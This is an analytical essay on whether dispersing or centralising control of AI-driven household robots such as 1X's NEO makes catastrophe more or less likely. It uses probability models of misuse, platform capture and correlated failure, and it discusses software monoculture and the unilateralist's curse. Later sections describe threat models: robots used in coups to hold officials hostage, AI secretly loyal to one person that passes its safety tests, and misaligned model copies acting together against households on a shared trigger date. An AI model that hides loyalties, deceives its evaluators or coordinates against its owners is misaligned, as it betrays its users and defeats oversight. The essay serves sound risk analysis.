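# Does spreading control of AI-driven robots across millions of owners help or hurt safety?

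## Household robots and who controls them

Household robots are mobile, AI-driven machines that work in private homes and can handle objects using arms or other means. The first general-purpose models went on sale in 2025. Such a robot can fetch, carry, open doors and handle kitchen items, so it matters who can tell it what to do. A controller is any person, organisation or AI system able to decide what a robot does, whether or not it owns the robot. The controller may be the family that bought the robot, the company that wrote its software, an employee of that company wearing a headset in another city, a government with legal power over the company, or a criminal who has broken into the company's servers.

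If robots of this kind reach millions of homes, control over them could be dispersed, with each household deciding what its own robot does and which software it runs, or central, with one organisation able to command or reprogram a large number of robots at once. There are good arguments on both sides about which makes a catastrophe less likely. A company or government that can reprogram a million robots can use them to attack the people around them, and so can anyone who steals its passwords. A million separate owners would be much harder to recruit, and their robots would be much harder to hack all at once. But some of those owners will want to hurt people, and many will never install software fixes. A central organisation might also be able to halt every robot as soon as a dangerous fault is discovered, which no individual owner could do.

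### How a household robot works

NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-founded company 1X, is a convenient example because the company has published its specifications and some of its sales terms. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *NEO Home Robot* at a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, with deliveries starting in 2026, mainly in the United States. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). It can carry 55 pounds (25 kg), with a limit of 18 pounds (8 kg) per arm, and walks at 1.4 metres a second. Its 842 watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, and the robot plugs itself in to recharge.

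Suppose the owner asks NEO to put a cup in the sink. Two fisheye cameras and four microphones record the room and the request, while motion sensors track the position of each limb. Robots usually rely on a vision-language-action model, a type of AI model that converts camera images and an instruction into motor commands. According to Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, these models let robots follow vague instructions and act in situations that their programmers never anticipated. 1X uses its own model, Redwood, for chores and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for conversation. The motors move the arm by pulling on tendons, and the cameras record the result.

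A maker can run the AI model on a computer inside the robot or on servers in a data centre. An onboard computer keeps the robot working when the connection drops. Servers allow bigger models, but a fault or an intruder there can affect every robot that depends on them. NEO has an onboard Nvidia computer but still depends on 1X for software updates. It also has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, and Jang and colleagues promised that its abilities would grow with every update. An over-the-air update, meaning new software delivered through a network, can change what the robot does overnight.

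For chores that NEO does not know, the owner can schedule "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset supervises the robot remotely, with access to its body and cameras, according to Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Merritt also noted that when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that autumn, it performed none of its tasks autonomously. That test is old by AI standards, but NEO's autonomy was still limited the following summer. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO's hands were impressive but still needed reliable autonomy before they could handle everyday chores, and OODA Loop carried a report that 1X had yet to specify which functions would work without human help at launch. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, with a phone app and a headset.

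### The layers of control

Buying a robot like this settles who owns it, but not who holds several other powers over it. The table lists six of these powers. Its third column describes a NEO that a household has bought outright. The last column describes an invented case, a rented robot with a different controller for each layer.

| Layer | What the controller decides | A purchased NEO | An invented rented robot |
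|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Who may keep, sell or scrap the robot | The household, with limits on resale | A leasing company |
| Daily commands | Which chores it does, and when | The household, by voice or app | The family that rents it |
| Choice of AI model | How it interprets and carries out a command | 1X | An AI company that licenses its model |
| Authority to install updates | What software it runs tomorrow | 1X supplies the updates; the pre-order terms do not cover a right to refuse them | The robot's maker |
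| Remote operation | Who can move its limbs from elsewhere | A 1X employee in scheduled sessions, or the household | A contractor's call centre |
| Remote stop | Who can halt it from outside the home | No such command in the published specifications | A government safety agency |

The invented robot is plausible. Leasing already separates ownership from use. Boston Dynamics' lease for its four-legged robot Spot (2023) keeps the machine as the company's "sole and exclusive property". Subscribers to 1X's NEO commit to six months, then either extend the plan or return the robot, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. A robot's body and software can also come from different firms. In June 2026 Nvidia presented a reference design for a humanoid that uses the chassis of the Chinese maker Unitree, according to Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots,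 targeting China over national security* (2026).

Even customers who buy a robot outright have fewer rights over it than over an ordinary appliance. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid customers to resell it. They also leave much unsettled, because customers see the full Terms of Sale only at purchase.

Control over software updates matters more than the other layers because whoever installs the updates can change most of the others, including how the robot responds to its owner's voice, whether it respects the "no go" zones that The Robot Report lists among NEO's privacy features, who can log in to operate it, and whether a stop command works. Even if a household gives the robot all its daily orders, someone else can replace the software that carries them out. Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement*, which covers its robot vacuums, allows the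 company to install updates automatically without further notice or consent.

The household still has some control because it physically possesses the robot and can switch it off or lock it in a cupboard. Switching off the home router is less certain to work, because a robot with a 5G connection can still reach its maker.

### Four arrangements

The six layers could combine in dozens of ways, but four arrangements cover most of what people have built or proposed.

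In a company-run fleet, a company owns the robots, chooses their software and operates them for customers. The company controls everything except, perhaps, what customers ask the robots to do each day. Robot rental in China is moving toward this model. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* names Unitree and AGIBOT, the two largest makers of humanoids, as leaders in renting out robots, and forecasts that dedicated platforms will manage and maintain the leased machines.

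Household robots also count as centrally controlled if their maker chooses the AI model and sends the updates, though it doesn't look that way to the families who own them. Each family tells its robot what to do, but the maker can reprogram all the robots at once, even if millions of people own them.

Under full household control, the family controls all six layers. It picks the AI model, decides whether to accept updates, and is the only party that can access or stop the robot remotely. This requires software that the maker cannot change without the family's knowledge. One option is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Of the four arrangements, only this one fully disperses control.

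Under state-licensed control, a public authority decides which robots, software or owners may operate, and can withdraw its permission. It may also be able to stop robots remotely. Licensing can be combined with any of the other three arrangements, so a state might oversee one big fleet or millions of independent owners. Ingold proposes something close to this for the United States, with four tiers of risk. Robot vacuums fall in the second tier, home robots with arms in the third, and humanoids that care for children, patients or the elderly in the fourth. Makers would have their robots assessed before sale, with pre-approved plans for later changes to the AI model. Little of this exists, and as of March 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. US regulators announced a ban on new imports of foreign-made humanoids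 in July, but it doesn't address who controls a robot after it is imported.

Today's products fit the second arrangement. A household that buys a NEO owns the robot, and 1X supplies its model and updates. A NEO on subscription is closer to part of a company-run fleet, since 1X can expect to get the robot back.

### How many robots there are

Very few of these robots are in homes yet. The best available counts cover only humanoids, not household robots of other shapes. For 2025, the research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments at around 15,000, the Associated Press reported, while Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations. Counterpoint Research (2026) recorded more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, up nearly 300% on a year earlier. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台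 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Most of the robots went to businesses, laboratories and stages. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year. Reception and guide work accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. That leaves under 3%, or fewer than about 700 robots, for all other uses, including homes. The number in homes could be higher if some private buyers were counted under research or entertainment. Unitree's R1, which Ingold describes as home-capable, costs only $4,900, and anyone can order one.

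Manufacturing is also concentrated. Five companies accounted for about 85% of third-quarter shipments, including AGIBOT at 28.8% and Unitree at 26.1%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the home market is similarly concentrated, millions of owners would depend on a few companies for updates.

Companies plan to put many more robots in homes than are there now. 1X sold out its first-year production of 10,000 NEOs within five days and aims for 100,000 by 2027, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In the spring of 2026, 1X was still using the factory's output internally and for research. It also has a deal to place up to 10,000 NEOs with companies by 2030, so not all later output will go to families, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed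 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Tesla has slipped further and now plans customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid for late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to trouble with hands, durability and AI.

Millions of household robots are some years off. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will grow nearly 95% a year, to more than 510,000 a year by 2030. At that rate, roughly a million humanoids would have shipped in total by the end of 2030, for all uses. Omdia expects that annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s, as reported by Fortune (2026).

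Robot vacuums and consumer drones are the closest things to household robots that millions of people already own. Neither is a household robot in the sense used here, because a typical robot vacuum has no arms and a typical consumer drone does no housework. But both are privately owned, connect to networks and move under software control, and both have a record of hacking, repair and regulation that household robots are too new to have.

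### What a robot could contribute to a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means thousands of deaths or more, or a seizure of power that nobody can reverse. A robot dropping a pan of boiling water on its owner, or a fault that injures a hundred people, would be serious but would not qualify.

A single NEO is a weak weapon. Its body is soft and its joints have no pinch points. At its top running speed of 6.2 metres a second, the 30 kg robot has about 575 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 1/250 that of a 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h. Most of the danger comes from what it can do with its hands, because a robot dexterous enough to unload a dishwasher can also pick up a knife or turn on a gas hob while people in the house are asleep.

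The number of household robots affects the risk of catastrophe more than their strength does. For 10,000 robots to cause 3,000 deaths directly, three in every ten would have to kill someone before people switched them off, which is hard to imagine with present machines. With ten million robots, about one in 3,300 would be enough. The few hundred or few thousand humanoids in homes today therefore cannot cause a catastrophe by themselves, whoever controls them.

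Seizing power requires holding buildings and streets against police and soldiers, not just killing people. A light, splash-proof robot with four hours of battery life, which Merritt observed sometimes falls over, is poor at that. It could still help people or AI systems that have other means of seizing power. It could watch and listen inside homes, threaten the occupants, or do manual work for an AI system that has no body. Heavier and harder humanoids, which are the dominant type in industry according to The Next Web, would face fewer physical limits.

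NEO's hardware limits will also last longer than its limits in skill. It will never lift more than its motors allow, but it is clumsy partly because of its software, which 1X intends to keep improving after the sale. A fleet that is harmless on delivery could become much more capable a year later without anyone touching the machines, through the same update channel, which the household does not run.

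## How the number of controllers changes the odds of disaster

Spreading control across more owners has two opposite effects on the risk of catastrophe. It increases the number of people who could misuse a robot, but it also divides the robots into groups that an attacker has to capture separately. Basic probability theory is enough to compare these effects. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved for household robots, so every input below is an assumption, but the calculations show how the answer changes with the inputs.

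### One dangerous owner among many

Suppose N owners each control one robot, and each has the same chance p of causing a serious incident in a given year. The chance that one owner causes no incident that year is 1 − p. If the owners act independently, the chance that none of them causes an incident is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a million owners independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. At the same risk per owner, the chance is about 10% with 100,000 owners and over 99.99% with ten million.

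*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can destroy it. The median wait for the first disaster is roughly 0.7 divided by N × p, or about eight months for the million robot owners. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applied the formula to the roughly 180,000 people who had published repeatedly on genetic techniques. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median wait would be 3.8 years.

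A robot owner is much less dangerous than someone who can make a plague. One household robot might kill a few people, but to kill thousands, its owner would have to use it for something bigger, such as making a weapon. If one serious incident in 10,000 grew into a catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe with a million owners would fall from 63% to about 1 in 10,000.

Owners also differ in how likely they are to cause an incident, and Sotos noted that, for the same average, unequal chances make an incident more likely. In the extreme case, if one of a million owners is certain to cause an incident and the rest are harmless, the average p is still one in a million, but the chance of an incident is 100%. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a less extreme example, in which the median wait is 251 years with 2,755 actors at one in a million each, but drops to 4.2 years if just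 one of them has a 15% chance. Keeping robots away from a few very dangerous people could therefore reduce the risk more than halving the number of owners would.

### Capturing robots in bulk

A platform is a group of robots that share the same software, servers or AI model, and so share the same flaws. Suppose a million robots belong to one platform, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of capturing it. Now suppose ten makers each run a separate platform of 100,000 robots, and each platform has an independent 1% chance of capture each year.

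The expected number of captured robots is 10,000 a year in both cases, since 1% × 1,000,000 for the single platform equals 10 × 1% × 100,000 for the ten platforms. But the losses are bunched differently, which matters if a catastrophe requires some minimum number of hostile robots.

If the minimum is 500,000, the chance of catastrophe with a single platform is 1% a year. With ten platforms, the attacker has to capture at least five in the same year. There are 252 ways to pick five platforms out of ten, and the chance of capturing one particular five and no others is 0.01^5 × 0.99^5. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of about 2 in 100 million, and the chance of capturing six or more adds almost nothing.

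If a catastrophe takes at least 50,000 robots, capturing any one platform is enough. The probability that all ten escape capture is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.6%. Splitting the robots makes the risk about 400,000 times smaller if a catastrophe takes 500,000 robots, and almost ten times larger if it takes 50,000.

The switch happens when the attacker needs 100,000 robots, the size of one of the ten platforms. Up to that number, any one platform is enough, so each extra platform gives the attacker another chance. Just above that number, the attacker needs two platforms in the same year, and the risk drops to 0.4%, less than half the risk with a single platform. The table compares other ways of dividing the robots.

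| How a million robots are divided | Yearly chance of losing at least 50,000 | Yearly chance of losing at least 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 platform of 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 platforms of 100,000 | 9.6% | About 2 in 100 million |
| 20 platforms of 50,000 | 18% | Practically zero |
| 100 platforms of 10,000 | 0.3% | Practically zero |
| 1,000,000 separate robots | Practically zero | Practically zero |

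For the lower threshold, the risk rises as control is divided among more platforms, until each platform is only just big enough for a catastrophe, and then drops sharply. A partial split can therefore be worse than either extreme. In the last row, attackers capture about 10,000 robots every year, give or take a few hundred, and essentially never 50,000. But if 5,000 robots were enough for a catastrophe, this arrangement would produce one every year. The last row is also unrealistic, because a million households would not run a million unrelated kinds of software. Five companies ship about 85% of humanoids, so the present market is closer to the top of the table.

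Nobody knows the real threshold, and it can change because it depends on what the attacker wants to do and how capable the robots are. If software updates make each robot more dangerous, an attacker needs fewer of them. Ten platforms could then become the riskier arrangement instead of the safer one, even if each platform still controls the same robots.

### When the platforms share a part

The 2-in-100-million figure holds only if the ten platforms fail independently. Competing makers may buy the same chip, license the same AI model or use the same code for Bluetooth connections. A single fault or attack involving a shared component could then disable many machines at once or make them dangerous, which is called a common-mode failure.

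Suppose every robot uses the same Bluetooth library, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw in it that lets an attacker take over all million robots. The single platform's risk rises from 1% to 1.1% (1 − 0.99 × 0.999). With ten platforms and a threshold of 500,000 robots, the risk rises from 2 in 100 million to 0.1%, nearly all of it from the library. Splitting the robots now reduces the risk by a factor of 11 instead of 400,000. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, splitting only halves the risk, from 2% to 1%.

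With a threshold of 50,000, the shared library raises the ten platforms' risk only from 9.6% to 9.7%. So a shared component removes most of the benefit of splitting control but leaves the drawback.

Platforms can also fail together without sharing any part. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains this with a standard formula from reliability engineering. If defences A and B fail with average probabilities Q(A) and Q(B), the chance that both fail is Q(A) × Q(B) plus a covariance, which is positive when the attacks that defeat A also tend to defeat B. If two platforms each had a 1% chance of capture per year and were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. But suppose that in one year out of ten, hackers know a technique with a 10% chance of working against each platform, and in other years nothing works. Each platform's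 average risk is still 1%, but the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct. Part of the evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than expected by chance. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways.

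AI-written software has the same problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents and found substantial common-mode failure. In a larger test of 224 problems and twelve models, Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote and got less than half the reliability gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. If competing robot makers all use AI to write their code, their products may share more flaws than one would expect from separate companies.

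The AI models inside the robots may also fail in the same ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that language models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than chance. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that strong models from different companies behaved more alike than weak models from the same company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. The closest evidence for robots is *When Robots Obey the Patch* by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), which found that one attack on a robot's vision worked across different vision-language-action models.

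None of this evidence measures how often one attack would capture robots from several makers. Two systems can give the same wrong answer without sharing a security hole, and an attacker can fool a robot's cameras without taking command of it. Diversity still helped in the older software experiments, where systems built from several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions. The evidence is good enough to reject the 2-in-100-million figure, but not to estimate the correct one.

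### The software monoculture debate

Computer security experts had a similar argument about personal computers in the 2000s. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They called this dominance a monoculture, like a region where every farmer plants the same crop.

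Geer and colleagues argue that an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control, or it can spread from one machine to the next. Experts can guard the few unique targets, but ordinary users cannot guard the rest. If nearly all their computers have the same flaws, a worm (malicious software that spreads between devices without human help) can move between them with little guesswork. They cite the Nimda and Slammer worms as examples. Adding different kinds of computer offers protection, but adding more identical ones does not, because the same attack reaches them too.

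"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or critical industry. In the probability model, such a cap helps only against attackers who need a majority of the machines. Suppose the million robots are split between two independent platforms of 500,000, each with a 1% chance of capture. If a catastrophe takes more than 500,000 robots, the attacker needs both platforms, and the risk falls from 1% with a single platform to 0.01%. If it takes 500,000 or fewer, capturing either platform is enough, and the risk rises to about 2%.

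Critics objected that diversity requires more money and expertise. In Geer and Aucsmith's exchange *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to run and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case one has a design defect.

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 paper, later accepted part of this criticism. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two, and that a mixed network gives attackers more ways in, because they can attack any part or several at once. He added that two systems are little better than one, because the diversity that protects potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties.

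Under the cost objection, a 1% yearly chance of capture for each small platform may be too optimistic, because ten small makers will probably have weaker security teams than one large one. With a threshold of 500,000, though, each platform's chance would have to reach about 15% before ten independent platforms became as risky as the single one at 1%, and a fifteenfold difference is large. With a threshold of 50,000, the objection is much stronger. The ten platforms are already the riskier choice, and doubling each one's chance of capture raises the total risk from 9.6% to 18%.

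Schneier also thought that the 2003 paper exaggerated how alike computers are. Two machines with the same software can have different firewalls, settings and updates, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Such differences are less reassuring for household robots, because their owners have fewer settings to change and an attacker who uses the maker's update system does not have to get past each home's defences.

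The US Air Force faced this choice when it moved to standardise its desktop computers, and it asked for a workshop on the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported the findings. Standardising is a good defence against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can choose one configuration and lock it down. But it makes attacks on software flaws worse, because attackers can use the same flaw against every machine. The report recommended going ahead, but with "artificial diversity", in which each copy of a program arranges its memory differently. An attack written for one copy then tends to crash the others instead of taking them over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended this combination as a sensible policy.

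Robot makers could also arrange memory differently in each robot, so that an attempted hijacking is more likely to crash the robot instead. A crashed robot is usually safer than a hijacked one, although a crash could injure someone the robot is helping down the stairs. Rearranging memory would not stop an attacker who has stolen the maker's credentials, because every robot would accept the attacker's update as genuine.

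### The unilateralist's curse

A large number of owners can be dangerous even if none of them are malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everyone means well and anyone can act alone. If the members judge separately whether an action would do good, the one who overestimates its value the most decides what happens. One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

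In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action, with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, one person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about half for four people, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. This is the same formula as for misuse, except that the harm comes from honest mistakes rather than malice.

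For household robots, the action might be publishing altered software that removes the maker's safety limits. Most owners able to do this might think it reckless, but one who thinks the limits are pointless is enough. The curse applies here because publication affects everyone, but not when owners change only their own robots. If a million households each faced the model's choice for their own robot, about 160,000 would make the mistake. A company deciding for all of them would have a 16% chance of making it with all million robots. The average number of badly altered robots is the same in both cases, as it was for captured robots, and which arrangement is worse again depends on the threshold.

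Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should share information, hold a vote, defer to existing institutions or demand stronger evidence before acting. They also described the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block something useful. If a repair works only when every robot has it, and each of a million owners has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, there is a 63% chance that at least one owner refuses and the repair fails. Rules that require several parties to approve a command have a similar weakness, because each party can veto it.

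But acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it was "not at all clear" that more conformity would have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on that concession with examples such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who defied the authorities to save people. A commenter on the post added that the argument assumes everyone is aiming at the common good. This matters for robots because an owner who refuses a command could be holding up a safety fix or helping to stop a coup.

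Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the model but argued that institutions usually limit the damage. For example, a researcher can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate because later tests are meant to catch side effects. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Catastrophes involving household robots would fit all three. He also warned that a large technology company can release a harmful product to so many people that regulators struggle to reverse the release, so reducing the number of decision-makers doesn't remove the need for outside checks.

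### Attackers who adapt

The model assumes that attacks strike each platform at a fixed rate, but real attackers choose their targets. Geer argued in *Monoculture* that Windows attracted nearly all attacks because it ran on nearly all desktops. If robots follow the same pattern, a platform of a million will face more attempts than one of 100,000, so giving both a 1% chance of capture overstates the smaller one's relative risk.

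In the model, attackers must capture five platforms within one year, but if nobody notices the intrusions, they can collect platforms over a longer period. Over ten years, each independent platform has a 9.6% chance of capture, and attackers have about a 1 in 750 chance of holding at least five of the ten by the end. That is still far below the 9.6% risk with a single platform, but thousands of times higher than the yearly calculation implies. The benefit of splitting the robots therefore depends partly on how quickly makers detect a break-in and recover control.

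AI that can search many platforms for flaws at once would make break-ins less independent, even if the makers shared no components. Suppose that in one year out of ten, attackers have a new AI tool with a 10% chance of breaking into each of the ten platforms, and that in other years they have no way in. Each platform's average yearly risk is still 1%. The chance of losing at least five in the same year is about 1.6 in 10,000, nearly 7,000 times what it would be if the break-ins were independent. The chance of losing at least one falls from 9.6% to 6.5%, because the break-ins are concentrated in the bad years. Makers could use the same tool to find the flaws first, but the fixes help only if they reach the robots before the attackers do.

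The 1% also covers only capture by outsiders. An organisation that already commands a million robots could misuse them without finding a flaw, so the risk of central control must also include the chance that it would do so.

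## The danger of one controller commanding many robots

The main argument for spreading control is that whoever already commands the robots could misuse them. People who seize or abuse power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. Robots that all obey one source can do the same work without the chance of refusal, so nobody should command a very large number of them. Critics can challenge every step of this argument, and it is stronger for military robots than for robots that wash dishes.

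### The people a coup needs

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to occupy buildings and technicians to keep the power on. Any of them can stall, refuse or warn the government, and the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved. If each person in a plot independently has a 1% chance of giving it away, a plot of 10 people stays secret about 90% of the time. With 100 people, that falls to 37%, and with 500, to under 1%.

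Refusal works similarly. Suppose a coup needs at least 500 of 1,000 soldiers to obey, and each has a 40% chance of obeying. About 400 will obey, and if they decide independently, the chance of reaching 500 is practically zero. If the soldiers are replaced with 1,000 robots running the same AI model, and that model has a 40% chance of obeying an illegal order, the robots all decide the same way, so the plotters have a 40% chance of getting the force they need.

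Real soldiers do not decide independently. They watch each other and want to be on the winning side, so a coup that looks successful can persuade people to join who would have refused on their own. Soldiers have also often fired on crowds when ordered to. Human refusal is therefore a weaker check than in the calculation, though plotters still cannot know beforehand who will refuse.

A maker could train all its robots to reject any order to attack people, and they might refuse more reliably than soldiers, who can be threatened with a court martial. But whoever controls the software updates could remove that protection. A plotter would have to win over, deceive or replace only the few employees who can release new software, rather than persuade 500 soldiers.

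### Loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the paper in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper describes three ways such a takeover could happen.

One danger is AI systems that are loyal to whoever holds an office. A president, general or company chief could replace human staff with AI systems that obey the person at the top. The leader could then give an illegal order without having hidden anything in the software, and the people who might have objected would no longer work there. For household robots, the office could be chief executive of the manufacturer or head of a state licensing agency. Whoever takes over the post, by whatever means, also takes control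 of the robots.

Another is secret loyalty, in which someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve its users. The model passes its safety tests and behaves normally until it is time to act for that person. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so it might spread to institutions that never dealt with the person who planted it. A household robot could have such a loyalty and still obey a family for years. Giving the family full control wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, because an open-weight model they download still contains whatever its developer trained into it. Outsiders can at least test an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

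The last is exclusive access to very powerful AI. A group with much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan, persuade, design weapons and break into computers. Household robots matter less here, though the group could break into them too.

These scenarios depend on AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists. Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with armies and governments that hand such work to AI. A plotter could use household robots for physical work and surveillance without recruiting people who could object, but the robots don't replace soldiers.

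### Household robots against an army

Robots as light as NEO would lose a fight with police or soldiers, but a coup doesn't have to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues noted that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few hundred robots in the homes of ministers, judges and senior officers could hold people hostage or keep these officials from reaching their posts for a few hours. The robots' maker would know the addresses.

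Household robots would be more useful to someone who already has armed supporters. A president with a loyal police force may have too few officers to watch millions of people, and robots with cameras, microphones and hands in those people's homes would reduce the number needed. A government that can give orders to a robot maker is therefore more dangerous than the maker acting alone. A household fleet could also help make a seizure of power permanent, even if it played no part in the fighting.

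### Musk's "robot army"

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made the best-known argument for keeping strong influence over a robot fleet in one person's hands. In October 2025, when Tesla's shareholders were about to vote on awarding him up to $1 trillion in stock, he said on an earnings call that he wanted the voting power, not the money, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He feared building an "enormous robot army" and then losing his job, and he was not comfortable building it without "at least a strong influence" over it. He wanted a stake in the mid-20s per cent, which he thought would still let shareholders fire him if he went insane. An important word differs in Finviz's *2 Big Highlights From Tesla's Q3 Earnings Call*, where Musk is uncomfortable "wielding" the army rather than building it.

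The army would consist of Optimus humanoids. Musk spoke of a production line for a million robots a year, then 10 million of the next version and 50 to 100 million of the one after that, far more than the number of soldiers in any army. Tesla has so far reported no revenue from Optimus, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Ewing's *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote on Elon Musk's Pay* (2025) reported that Musk's supporters took the remark to mean he wanted to keep the robots out of the wrong hands. Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, made a commercial argument, warning that Tesla would fall behind rivals such as Google DeepMind if Musk left (eWeek, *Elon Musk Wants $1 Trillion to Build Tesla's Robot Army*).

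Critics doubted anyone could restrain Musk. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, told investors that the plan would bring back robber barons with "near-absolute control". Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, said Tesla's directors were not independent, which Denholm disputed. Ewing also noted that Tesla had used a Texas law to bar lawsuits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the company. In *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, Dow (2026) thought Musk wanted total control of Tesla, whatever he told investors.

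Shareholders approved the plan in November 2025 with 75% of the votes, according to INET, an economics research institute. A year later, Musk controlled about a fifth of the votes at Tesla but more than 80% at SpaceX, his rocket company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, roughly estimated that a merger of the two could have given him 74% of the votes in the combined company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, reported that the companies ended their talks on 7 December 2026 because they could not agree on terms, including what each was worth.

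Musk's argument accepts much of the case against central control. He treats command over the robots as a form of power and worries about who will have it after him. But other people have the same reason to worry about Musk. Shareholders' power to fire him is also a slow safeguard, because they need weeks to call a vote and a command can reach every connected robot in minutes.

Musk said on the 2025 call that Optimus used Grok, a large language model, to recognise and produce speech. Grok's developer, xAI, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. If Optimus still uses Grok, a company that Musk firmly controls supplies part of the robot's software, even though other shareholders could outvote him at Tesla.

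On the same call, Musk suggested using parked Teslas as a single AI computer. A hundred million cars with a kilowatt of computing each would provide 100 gigawatts. Tesla would control this computer even though customers owned the cars.

### One AI model in a million homes

The single controller could be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If a million families own robots that run copies of the same misaligned model, the robots may act together against all of them. In a crisis, the model might control every robot, even though each family nominally controls its own.

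Identical copies do not always act alike. Copies of the same chatbot will argue opposite sides of a question if different users ask them to, and a robot that has spent a year with one family has different instructions and memories from the robot next door. The danger comes from whatever all the copies share, such as a goal that training instilled by accident and that no family's instructions can override. The copies would also need to act at the same time, which they could do without exchanging messages if they all responded to the same date or public event.

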